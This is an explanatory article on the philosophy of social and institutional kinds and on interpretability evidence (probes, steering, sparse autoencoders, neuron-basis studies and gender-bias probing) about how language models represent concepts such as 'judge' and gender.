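# How language models represent social and institutional concepts: the empirical evidence

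## What social and institutional concepts are, and what it would take for a model to represent one

Social and institutional concepts apply to people and things because of what human beings do, accept or expect. *Judge*, *spouse*, *contract* and *money* are examples, as are *working class*, *feminine* and *unfair* in a looser sense. Large language models produce all of these words fluently. Researchers study what underlies that fluency by reading the numbers a model computes while it processes a sentence, changing some of them, and comparing them across models. Their results also bear on an older philosophical dispute over whether social categories mark real divisions in the world or only ones that people have made.

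Suppose a governor signs a commission appointing a lawyer as a judge, and she takes the oath. She can now send people to prison, although her body and her knowledge of the law are the same as before. She is a judge because of the appointment, and the appointment works because people in that state treat such appointments as making someone a judge.

### Statuses, roles and evaluations

The best-known account of such cases is the philosopher John Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). It separates brute facts, such as the fact that there is snow near the summit of Everest, from institutional facts, which need a human institution to exist. Institutional facts hold only by human agreement, but they are not matters of opinion. For example, a defendant who refuses to accept that the woman on the bench is a judge still goes to prison if she sentences him to it.

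Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, gives the general form of these facts as "X counts as Y in context C". Here X is the lawyer with her commission and her oath, Y is the status of judge, and C is the court system of one state. She does not have that status outside C. Searle calls rules of this form constitutive because they create the activity they govern. For example, nobody could give checkmate without the rules of chess, whereas people could still drive without a speed limit.

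A status matters for what it lets people do. A knife cuts because of its shape, but a judge's signature can free a prisoner only because others accept it as a judge's signature. Searle calls the rights, duties, permissions and authority that come with a status "deontic powers". A judge may issue warrants, for example, and must step aside if her brother is the defendant. That duty gives her a reason to act whether or not she wants to. Understanding what a judge is therefore requires knowing what follows from being one, as well as being able to recognize one.

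One status can also be the basis for another. In Searle's example, certain noises count as a sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, the promise as a contract, and the contract as getting married. Similarly, marks in ink count as the governor's signature, the signature helps to make someone a judge, and some of the words she then speaks count as a ten-year prison sentence. The formula fits some cases awkwardly. A group may start treating Sally as the boss with no prior rule in place, and founding a corporation doesn't give the new status to any existing person or object. Searle answers that these cases all involve a declaration, a speech act that makes something so by representing it as so. If that is right, institutional facts differ from facts about mountains in a way that matters for programs that learn from text, because commissions, statutes and contracts help to bring about the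 facts they state, while writing about Everest only describes it.

Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, sorts social categories by whether people must have thoughts about the category for it to exist, and whether they must think of each instance as belonging to it. Recession and racism require neither. An economy can be in recession in a society that has no concept of recession. Money and war require thoughts about the category but not recognition of each instance, so a border skirmish can grow into a war while both sides deny it. Prime ministers and permanent residents require both. Judges belong in this last group, since nobody becomes a judge unless the relevant officials regard her as one. Even when officials get the qualifying facts wrong, their judgment usually still determines whether she is a judge.

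Gender roles and social class look more like recession. No legislature enacted the expectation that women look after aging parents, and a person can have a working-class upbringing without anyone certifying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) draws a related distinction between overt and covert constructions. Everyone knows that an overt construction, such as being a US senator, is a human arrangement. On constructionist accounts, race and gender are covert because people take them for facts of nature, though social practice does much to produce them. A category can also persist without a rule. Some theorists model social regularities as equilibria, patterns that persist because each person does best by going along with what the others do. The boundary between such categories and enacted statuses isn't sharp, though. *Wife*,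 for example, names a legal status that also carries many unwritten expectations.

Evaluative concepts such as harm and unfairness differ from institutional ones such as judge, since a judge can be unfair and still be a judge. Searle contrasts the claim that Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632, which is a matter of fact, with the claim that Rembrandt was a better artist than Rubens, which depends on the attitudes of the people comparing them. Philosophers have never agreed on which kind of claim moral judgments are. In an experiment, a researcher can check "she is a judge" against a public register, but the labels for "she was unfair" nearly always come from human raters, so a model's score on those labels measures how well it agrees with the raters.

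### Three accounts of natural kinds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) introduces natural kinds as groupings that follow divisions found in nature itself, not ones that people have drawn for their own purposes. Read strictly, this definition excludes judges. But philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural, and whether social kinds can qualify depends a good deal on the answer.

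On the most demanding account, natural kinds exist independently of minds and have essences, properties that are necessary and sufficient for membership. Gold, for example, is the element with atomic number 79. The boundaries between elements are also sharp, since no atom falls between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18. *Judge* meets part of this standard, because the law often supplies necessary and sufficient conditions and a sharp boundary. But it is not a natural kind, because a legislature wrote those conditions, rather than discovering them as chemists discovered gold's atomic number, and could rewrite them next year. Gender roles and social classes fail for a different reason, because they have neither a sharp boundary nor any one property that all members share.

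Khalidi thinks it is a mistake to require real kinds to be independent of minds. Polyethylene and domestic dogs exist because of human activity, and beliefs and pains depend on minds, yet few people would consider them as unreal as unicorns. This is a good argument against one reason for excluding social kinds, but it doesn't show that any particular social kind is real.

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, gives a more permissive account of kinds as homeostatic property clusters. A homeostatic property cluster is a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Biological species are the central example. Members of a species share many features of body and behavior, though seldom all of them, and interbreeding is one of the mechanisms that keep those features together. On this view, unclear boundaries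 are not a defect. New species emerge from old ones through intermediate populations, so a definition that drew a sharp line through those populations would misdescribe evolution.

Boyd extends the account to any social kind that is useful for prediction or explanation. How far it applies to a kind depends on how much of the kind's definition is constrained by facts about the world rather than set by convention. The definition of a fish fork is largely arbitrary. Legal marriage in New York is a mixture, because it involves consent, which is a psychological matter with causes and effects, and the proper ordination of clergy, which is mostly convention. *Judge* seems to be a mixture too. If judges in some country tend to share a training, a guarded way of speaking in public and a distance from party politics, and if selection committees and professional discipline keep these traits together,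 then the traits form a cluster maintained by a mechanism. At least in that country, *judge* is plausibly a kind in Boyd's sense.

The philosopher Ron Mallon holds that social mechanisms can make a category useful for prediction, because a social role can keep a cluster of traits stable enough. Tsou, in *Social Construction, HPC Kinds, and the Projectability of Human Categories*, disagrees, arguing that categories in the human sciences support prediction when biological mechanisms underlie them. Tsou's view might therefore include some psychiatric conditions, but presumably not judges.

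Khalidi objects that the properties of kinds like *judge* can be linked by convention rather than by cause. If a legislature required permanent residents to be able to swim 100 meters underwater, every permanent resident could do so, but only because the law required it, and sociologists would have nothing to explain. Likewise, where the law requires judges to have law degrees, it is no discovery that they have them. Khalidi allows that causes can enter in two ways. A legal category may codify an existing pattern, as the Athenian constitution of 508/7 BCE probably did for the city's resident foreigners. A category may also acquire new regularities after its creation. For example, that most permanent residents of a country live in cities is a real finding, because no rule requires them to.

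On the loosest account, a kind is any grouping that supports induction, that is, reliable inference from some members to others. The philosopher W. V. Quine came close to this view, treating *kind* and *similarity* as almost one notion, and Matthew Slater has proposed keeping Boyd's stable clusters while dropping the demand for a mechanism behind them. Social kinds qualify most easily under this account. If learning that someone is a judge lets an observer predict her income, her working day and how strangers address her, then *judge* is a kind. But qualifying in this sense means little. Anjan Chakravartty, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that accounts this liberal collapse into conventionalism, the view that people rather than nature draw the boundaries.

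Some institutional kinds may not meet even this standard. Smit and Buekens (2023) argue that "regulatory kinds" such as countries, borders and kings are almost bound to be disjunctive, meaning that they group unlike things under one name. Institutions revise their classifications in response to regulatory pressure rather than to describe things accurately. The argument seems to apply to *judge*, since voters elect some judges, governments appoint others, and in several countries judging is a career that people enter soon after university.

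### People who change when others classify them

The philosopher Ian Hacking raised a difficulty that applies to all three accounts. People, unlike atoms, may change when experts classify them, and the classification then has to change as well. In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, Hacking calls this the looping effect and the people concerned "moving targets". His main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who showed two or three personalities. Within a decade the mean number was 17, and this in turn became part of the standard list of symptoms. Hacking thinks that there were certainly people in 1950 who would now be labelled as having high-functioning autism, but that this way of understanding oneself and living among others did not yet exist.

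Boyd accepts that classifying people changes them, an effect known as looping, but denies that this makes social kinds unreal. The influence runs through ordinary causes, such as what people read, hear and do, so it is part of the causal structure that a good category has to fit. Boyd adds that it would take a strong argument to show that looping undermines, for example, every generalization about the effect of unemployment on wages. That seems right for unemployment. Looping is much stronger for gender and psychiatric categories, and a generalization that held for one generation may fail for the next. Judges fall somewhere in between, because a new judge learns how judges behave partly from other people's idea of a judge, but her legal powers don't depend on her learning this. Looping also matters for the study of language models, because the text a model learns from comes from particular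 decades and places. If the people in a category have since changed, the model has learned from descriptions of how they used to be.

### What a language model has to work with

To build a language model, developers gather enormous amounts of text, including web pages, books, news reports, court opinions and computer code. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, in the direction that would have reduced the errors. The result is a base model. Further training to follow instructions turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind people chat with.

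A language model can learn how *judge* is used from the words around it, without being given a definition. Kennedy and Phillips (2023), in *The Participation Game*, connect the success of this approach to the linguist Zellig Harris's observation that words occur in characteristic positions relative to one another, so a word's neighbors reveal a good deal about its meaning. *Judge* appears near *ruled*, *sentenced* and *bench*, but also near *talent show* and *best in breed*, and the model has to distinguish these uses to predict text well.

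A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, typically several thousand long, called the hidden state, or activation. Each layer computes a token's new list from the previous layer's lists for that token and earlier ones. By the middle layers, the hidden state at the word *she* can therefore carry information about an oath three sentences back. The model computes new hidden states for every text, using weights that stay fixed after training. It then uses the final hidden state, *h*, to predict the next token. Each possible next token *v* has its own list of weights, *w*ᵥ, and the probability of *v* is proportional to exp(*w*ᵥ · *h*), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, which is why researchers describe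 concepts as regions or directions in that space.

### Decodable, used, shared, natural

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposes two conditions for a model to represent a concept. For the concept of a judge, some part of the model must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering that part must change the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. A model can meet one condition without the other, so it is best to treat them as separate findings. There are also two further claims that neither finding establishes.

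A concept is *decodable* if a classifier can read it from a model's hidden states. Given the hidden states for new sentences about various people, for example, the classifier can identify which of them are judges. But it could easily be relying on courtroom vocabulary, much as an image classifier described by Freiesleben told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A better test would use pairs of stories that share the robe, the courtroom and the nomination, and differ only in whether the senate confirmed the nominee.

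A concept is *used* if it affects the model's output. Researchers test this by steering, which means altering the hidden states along the direction associated with judges and observing how the output changes. On Searle's account, a status carries powers and duties, so if the model uses the status, the woman in the steered text should issue the warrant instead of applying for one, and step aside from her brother's trial. If steering only adds details such as a gavel, the researchers have probably found a stereotype. If nothing changes, the hidden states may contain the information without the model using it.

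A concept is *shared* if other models give it the same structure. Two training runs can encode the same information in quite different coordinates, so researchers can compare the distances between concepts instead of the coordinates themselves. For example, they can check whether both models place *judge* close to *magistrate*, somewhat further from *prosecutor* and a long way from *glacier*. The distances may match because courts are organized that way, or because both models were trained on much the same web pages.

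Finally, a concept is *natural* if it marks a real division in the world. Whether *judge* is natural depends on courts and the people in them, so no measurement on a single model could settle it. Someone who thinks *judge* is a natural kind has to specify an account of natural kinds, and then show that the category supports inferences beyond those that follow from the law. The natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that very different learners settle on the same high-level concepts because the world has that structure, would make agreement between models evidence of naturalness. Freiesleben draws a more modest lesson. If networks come to form the concepts that people have, this would suggest that people too form concepts to solve hard prediction problems, rather than having an inborn ability to find natural kinds. Models can also share a concept that marks no real division in the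 world. Those that have learned from the same novels might well encode *wizard* in a readable form, use it in their predictions and agree on its structure, even though wizards do not exist.

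## Reading a concept from a model and changing it: what probes and steering can show

Researchers usually test whether a concept is decodable by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes one score from a hidden state. They test whether the model uses the concept by steering, which means shifting the hidden state along a chosen direction and checking how the output changes. Many studies use the same direction for probing and steering, but the direction that best detects a concept is often not the one that best steers the model. Either test can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

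### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states carry information about who is a judge. She collects 1,000 short passages about various people and labels each passage 1 if the person holds judicial office and 0 if not. She then runs the model on every passage and saves the hidden state at one layer, usually at the last token, because the model has processed the whole passage only at that point. Each passage is now represented by a list of, say, 4,096 numbers.

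The probe is a second list of numbers, *w*, of the same length, and its score for a passage is *w* · *h*. In logistic regression, a common method, an algorithm converts the score into a probability that the person is a judge:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Training adjusts *w* and the constant *b* until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The language model itself doesn't change. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along that direction a passage's hidden state lies.

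The researcher then scores passages that she kept out of training. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random passage about a judge scores higher than a random passage about someone else. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Scores near 1 are common. For example, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) computed probes for true answers and for positive reviews in three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. The best probes reached 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out text.

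### Mean differences and steering

A simpler way to find a direction needs no training. The researcher averages the hidden states of the passages about judges and subtracts the average for the other passages. The result, *v*, is the mean difference. If the passages come in contrasting pairs, which match except for the concept, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same result.

To steer the model, she adds a multiple of this direction to the hidden state at some layer while the model runs:

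*h*′ = *h* + *a* · *v*

The number *a* sets the strength of the push, and a negative *a* pushes away from the concept. Later layers compute from *h*′ instead of *h*. Sadeghi and Becker scale the push to the length of the hidden state, so a strength of 0.1 means a push one tenth as long as the hidden state.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to steer with the mean difference. For pairs of hidden states, one with a concept and one without, the mean difference is the single vector that, when added to the states without the concept, brings them closest to their counterparts by average squared distance. This is true for the same reason that the average of a set of numbers has the smallest average squared distance to them. The mean difference also worked best for all seven behaviors tested on a 7-billion-weight Llama chat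 model. When steered toward refusal, for example, the model picked the refusing answer 90% of the time, compared with 80% using a classifier's direction. However, the theorem doesn't cover what later layers do with the changed hidden states, so it cannot guarantee any effect on the output.

### A good reader can be a poor lever

A small example shows how the two directions can differ. Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. Coordinate 1 tracks whether a person holds judicial office, and coordinate 2 tracks how formal the wording is. Writing about judges tends to be formal, so the mean difference is (1, 0.8). The two coordinates also rise and fall together among passages of the same class. Each has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so the covariance matrix Σ has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1).

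If both classes follow a bell-shaped distribution with this covariance, the best possible linear probe is the inverse of Σ times the mean difference. The inverse has rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), all divided by 0.36, so

*w* = (1 − 0.64, −0.8 + 0.8) / 0.36 = (1, 0)

The best probe gives formality no weight, even though passages about judges are more formal on average, because formality adds no information once coordinate 1 is known. If the average passage about a non-judge is at (0, 0), a passage with 0.5 on coordinate 1 has an expected formality of 0.4 whether or not it is about a judge.

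Steering along the mean difference, by contrast, adds 0.8 to formality for every 1 it adds to judicial office. If the steered model writes "the application is hereby granted", the researcher cannot tell whether the change in judicial office or the change in formality produced the sentence. The cosine between the two directions is 1/√1.64, or about 0.78, so the angle between them is 39 degrees.

Steering along (1, 0) leaves formality unchanged, so it moves the hidden state to a high value for office with average formality. Ordinary text seldom produces that combination, and later layers may not handle it well. Adding the mean difference instead moves the average non-judge passage exactly to the average judge passage. The mean difference is also nearly as good as the best probe in this example, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.76.

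In real models the gap can be much larger. The formula for the best probe uses the inverse of Σ, but Σ has thousands of rows and researchers estimate it from fewer passages than that, so the estimate has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a constant λ to every entry on its diagonal. When λ is small, the direction takes full account of the covariance, and as λ grows, it turns toward the mean difference. They tried 14 directions along this path. They compared them at steering strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount, so that no direction would look better merely because it disturbed the model more.

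For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. A sweep over ten layers gave the same result in 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and layer. The mean difference reached an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.89 when used as a probe. Steering with the best probe shifted the models toward true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them did 27% to 56% better, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. Probes also kept more of their performance than steering directions did when transferred from one model to another.

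Truthfulness and sentiment are not institutional concepts, so these numbers may not carry over to *judge*. But the gap may well be at least as large, because social categories are correlated with so many other traits. In ordinary text, judges are older, better educated and more formal than most other people, and a mean difference will include all of these traits.

### When steering has no effect

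If steering toward *judge* changes nothing, it doesn't follow that the model makes no use of the concept. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small push *v* into three factors. Let *r* be 1 for every token that expresses the concept and 0 for the rest, and let *Jv* be the change that the push makes to the score of each possible next token. The change in the total probability of the concept's tokens is then approximately

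σ(*Jv*) × σ(*r*) × corr(*r*, *Jv*)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor is large if the push changes the output at all. The second is large if the concept's words already have some probability in this context, but not nearly all of it. The third is large if the push favors the concept's words over others, and if it is negative, the push suppresses them.

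Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four families of models. The effect was 84% smaller when the first factor was low and 95% smaller when the second was low. At any moment, the output depended on only a few of several thousand directions, with a median of 23 to 47 depending on the model. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Steering toward *judge* will therefore do little in the middle of a soup recipe, where *warrant* and *verdict* have almost no probability before steering.

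These results suggest trying several contexts and several directions before concluding that a model doesn't use a concept. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the directions that influence the output, steering improved by 17% to 118% and detection accuracy fell by only 3%, so the same direction can sometimes both detect a concept and steer the model reasonably well. The model may also encode the concept nonlinearly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in the hidden state in this form, and mean-difference steering fails on them.

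### Sparse autoencoders and the return to neurons

Probes and mean differences only find concepts that the researcher thought of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a small second network that researchers train to rebuild the language model's hidden states from a large stock of directions, using only a few of them at a time. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers there might be 65,000 directions, which researchers call features. The autoencoder first computes an activation *a*ⱼ for each feature, setting negative values to zero, and then adds up the features *f*ⱼ in those proportions:

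*ĥ* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *b*

Training reduces the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty forces most activations to zero. A sentence in which a judge jails a burglar might leave only a few dozen features active, perhaps including ones for courts, prison and the past tense. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, and can steer the model by adding a multiple of *f*ⱼ to the hidden state.

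Researchers turned to this method because interpreting individual neurons seemed hopeless. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes one number from the hidden state, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result back to the hidden state. Anthropic (2023) argued that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things, like one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, so a single neuron helps represent several unrelated features.

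*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputed this. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition in image models, but now attributes the messiness of that evidence to faults in the old architecture and weak tools. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what is considered a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

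Technical work followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons have a single dominant role, though some mix unrelated ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what neurons add to the hidden state as well as what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

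This is good evidence against dismissing neurons, but Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. For each token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A neuron with a single function also may not have the function a researcher hopes for. One of Shone and Dunlap's neurons adds the name *John* both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. Similarly, a neuron that looks like a *judge* neuron might just promote the word, including in passages about dog shows.

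*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful* (2025) found that in many settings where probes built on autoencoder features had seemed helpful, they had no advantage over stronger baselines. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that steering with neurons works about as well as steering with trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

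### How a high probe score can mislead

When a probe has far fewer training examples than dimensions, it can almost always fit them perfectly. For example, if each passage is a list of 4,096 numbers, some direction will almost always separate 200 passages perfectly, even if the labels came from coin tosses. Only the score on held-out passages is informative, and those passages should differ from the training passages in more than the names. A researcher could, for instance, train the probe on American judges and test it on Indian ones.

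Researchers can also check a probe with control labels. They shuffle the labels and train the same kind of probe again, which should give an AUC of about 0.5 on held-out text. A higher AUC probably means that something, such as near-duplicate passages, has leaked from the training set into the test set. A stricter version gives each occupation an arbitrary label and keeps it the same in training and testing. If the probe learns that plumbers and judges are labeled 1 while nurses and senators are labeled 0, it can memorize occupations one by one, so its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the model represents judicial office.

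Word choice is a harder problem, because held-out passages usually share the vocabulary of the training passages. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for testing so many points. In a similar demonstration in the paper, a simple probe on BERT, an early language model, predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance even though the network's weights were random. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its hidden states still depended on the words in each sentence.

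One control is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Another is to compare the probe with a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that uses only how often each word occurs in a passage. If the baseline scores as well, the probe's score is not evidence of anything beyond vocabulary. The best control is to test the probe on pairs of sentences that have the same words but different meanings. "The senate confirmed Ruiz and rejected Chen" and "The senate rejected Ruiz and confirmed Chen" have identical word counts, so a probe that can tell from these sentences whether Ruiz became a judge must rely on something more.

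Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the concept can be decoded. Naseem (2026) points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the information in later computation.

### How a successful push can mislead

A large enough push in any direction will change a model's output, so researchers need to compare the effect of a concept's direction with that of random directions. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models toward "unknown" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, the share that turned into "I don't know" rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect on neutral text raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the "unknown" direction. The same comparison weakens the evidence that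 steering also helped the models recall facts. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the errors for which a model could sometimes produce the right answer, while random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%.

Researchers also have to measure success by the model's output, not by the probe's score. Adding *a* · *w* to a hidden state raises that score by *a* times the squared length of *w*, whatever happens to the text. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports nearly perfect control of probe scores, with typical strengths between about 4 and 12 but a few as high as 249. Since probe scores don't measure text quality, the study also had a language model rate the outputs for quality and naturalness without knowing how they were produced.

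Steering can have unintended effects even when the text remains fluent. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three models with five methods and measured nine areas of behavior, including ones they had not meant to change. Suppressing refusals lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against made-up facts shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Their standard procedure sensibly discards settings that alter predictions too much on ordinary instructions, but instructions about everyday tasks will not reveal a change in political views, so researchers also have to test for the traits most likely to change along with the concept.

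For *judge*, those traits include formality, age, gender and political outlook. A researcher can measure each of them in the steered text, and can steer toward formality alone to see how much of the effect it accounts for. It is better still to write the contrasting pairs so that both members are equally formal. In the two-coordinate example, the mean difference would then be (1, 0), so steering along it would not change formality. With the same covariance, the best probe would still have a different direction, proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting some of the formality cancels part of the variation in coordinate 1 among passages of the same class.

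## Gender and other social groups

Much of the research on social concepts in language models began with gender, and many papers report a "gender direction" in the hidden states. The phrase can refer to at least four things. The first is grammatical gender, which is a property of words. For example, the Spanish *mesa* (table) is feminine, so its article and adjectives have to be feminine too. The second is gendered words and names, such as *she*, *Mrs* and *Emily*, which indicate whether a person is a woman or a man. The third is stereotyped associations between gender and something else, such as nursing or repair work. The fourth is gender as a social position, which is what people in a society expect of someone, or allow or deny her, because they regard her as a woman. For example, they may expect her to care for aging parents.

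These four usually vary together in ordinary text, so a direction that separates passages about women from passages about men could track any of them. Most experiments have measured gendered words or stereotypes.

### The origin of the gender direction

The idea goes back to a 2016 paper by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. It studied word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. The differences between gendered pairs such as *he* and *she* pointed in roughly the same direction. The embeddings also reflected stereotypes, placing *engineer* closer to male pronouns and *nurse* closer to female ones.

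Researchers then tried to remove the bias by projection, which subtracts the part of each list that lies along the gender direction. If *u* is that direction scaled to length 1, projection replaces a word's list *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*) *u*

Every word then scores zero along *u*. Xiao and Li point out that doing this to every word also removes gender where the meaning requires it, as in a noun for a particular woman (*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, 2026). Gonen and Goldberg (2019) reported that such methods hid the stereotypes without removing them.

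A direction in a word embedding also can't show whether a model uses gender. Jesse Vig and colleagues tested this in 2020 with causal mediation analysis, now often called activation patching. They ran a model on two sentences that differed in gender, copied the value of one component from one run into the other, and measured how much the output changed. The components were either neurons or attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. Small sets of these components were responsible for the gender bias. Several experiments below use a version of this method.

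### Grammatical gender across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for grammatical concepts in Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each model and a separate probe for each concept in each language, then picked the 32 features that most affected each probe's score. For some concepts, up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. When they switched off every feature shared by at least two languages, the average performance of Llama's probes fell to 61%, not far above chance.

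They also set single features to high or low values while the models translated sentences. This often changed the intended category, for example by producing a masculine pronoun instead of a feminine one, and rarely affected the others. For some concepts, though, changing one feature was not enough, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense.

A gender feature that works in 15 languages can't be tracking a property of objects, because nouns for the same object can differ in gender between languages. The word for "table" is feminine in Spanish and French but masculine in German. The feature more likely responds to agreement, the forms of articles and adjectives that match a noun's gender. It may also respond partly to the gender of people, since pronouns for women and men are also labeled for gender.

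Xiao and Li tried to separate grammatical gender from social gender in Spanish and French. They placed about 6,000 nouns per language, all for inanimate things, into neutral template sentences, and used the mean difference between the masculine and feminine nouns as the direction for grammatical gender. They then projected this direction out and checked whether the models still distinguished 100 pairs of occupations such as *actor* and *actriz*. Template sentences gave a purer grammatical direction than sentences from Wikipedia, where writers tend to describe the moon (*luna*, feminine) as soft and emotional. The mean difference also did better than directions from trained classifiers.

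*Actor* and *actriz* differ in both grammatical gender and the gender of the person, so pairs like these can't fully separate the two. Words whose grammatical gender can differ from the person's could separate them. The Spanish *víctima* is feminine even when the victim is a man, and the German *Mädchen* (girl) is neuter. Replacing a male *víctima* with a female one in a story should change the model's activations along a direction for the gender of people, but not along one for grammatical gender.

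### Gendered words, and what a failed probe means

English has little grammatical gender, so English experiments mostly rely on gendered words. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, wrote 340 minimal pairs of sentences for each of four categories: gender, race, religion and age. The sentences in each pair differed only in a marker, such as *man* or *woman*, *White person* or *Black person*, *Christian colleague* or *Muslim colleague*, and *young employee* or *elderly employee*. They trained linear probes on six models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B. Every probe reached an AUC of 1.000 in every category.

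They then made the task more like ordinary text by keeping a marker in only 30% of the sentences. The rest mentioned just a *person* or an *individual* and received random labels. The AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

The drop follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Let *α* be the share of sentences with a marker. The AUC depends on pairs of sentences, one from each class. If at least one of the two has a marker, a good probe nearly always ranks them correctly. If neither has one, which happens with probability (1 − *α*)², the probe is right half the time. The best possible AUC is therefore about

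1 − (1 − *α*)² / 2

For *α* = 0.3 this gives 0.755. The real probes did slightly worse because they had only 300 sentences to learn from. The full formula also depends on the distance between the two groups of hidden states, but that distance was so large (8 to 40 standard deviations) that it hardly affected the result. Nonlinear probes cannot beat the limit either, because nothing in an unmarked sentence predicts its random label.

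In all six models, this distance was smallest for gender and largest for age. But the distance depends heavily on wording, and it fell by about half when a language model paraphrased the sentences. The larger distance for age therefore doesn't mean that age has more influence in the models.

The same theory explains when a null result is informative. Suppose an auditor tests a probe on 300 sentences, half from each class. If the probe performs at chance, its AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3 × 300), or 0.033. To pass a one-sided 5% significance test, the AUC has to exceed 0.555, which is 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5. By the formula above, even the best possible probe reaches this on average only if nearly 6% of the sentences carry a marker. An auditor with 300 customer emails, ten of which mention anyone's gender, will probably get a null result even if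 the model represents gender clearly. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

The required share of marked sentences rises in proportion as the groups get closer together. With several hundred sentences, a probe could therefore fail to find a distinction subtler than *man* and *woman* even if the model represents it. Behavioral tests can also miss bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, brought out race and gender bias of up to 12% in models that had seemed fair in simpler hiring tests.

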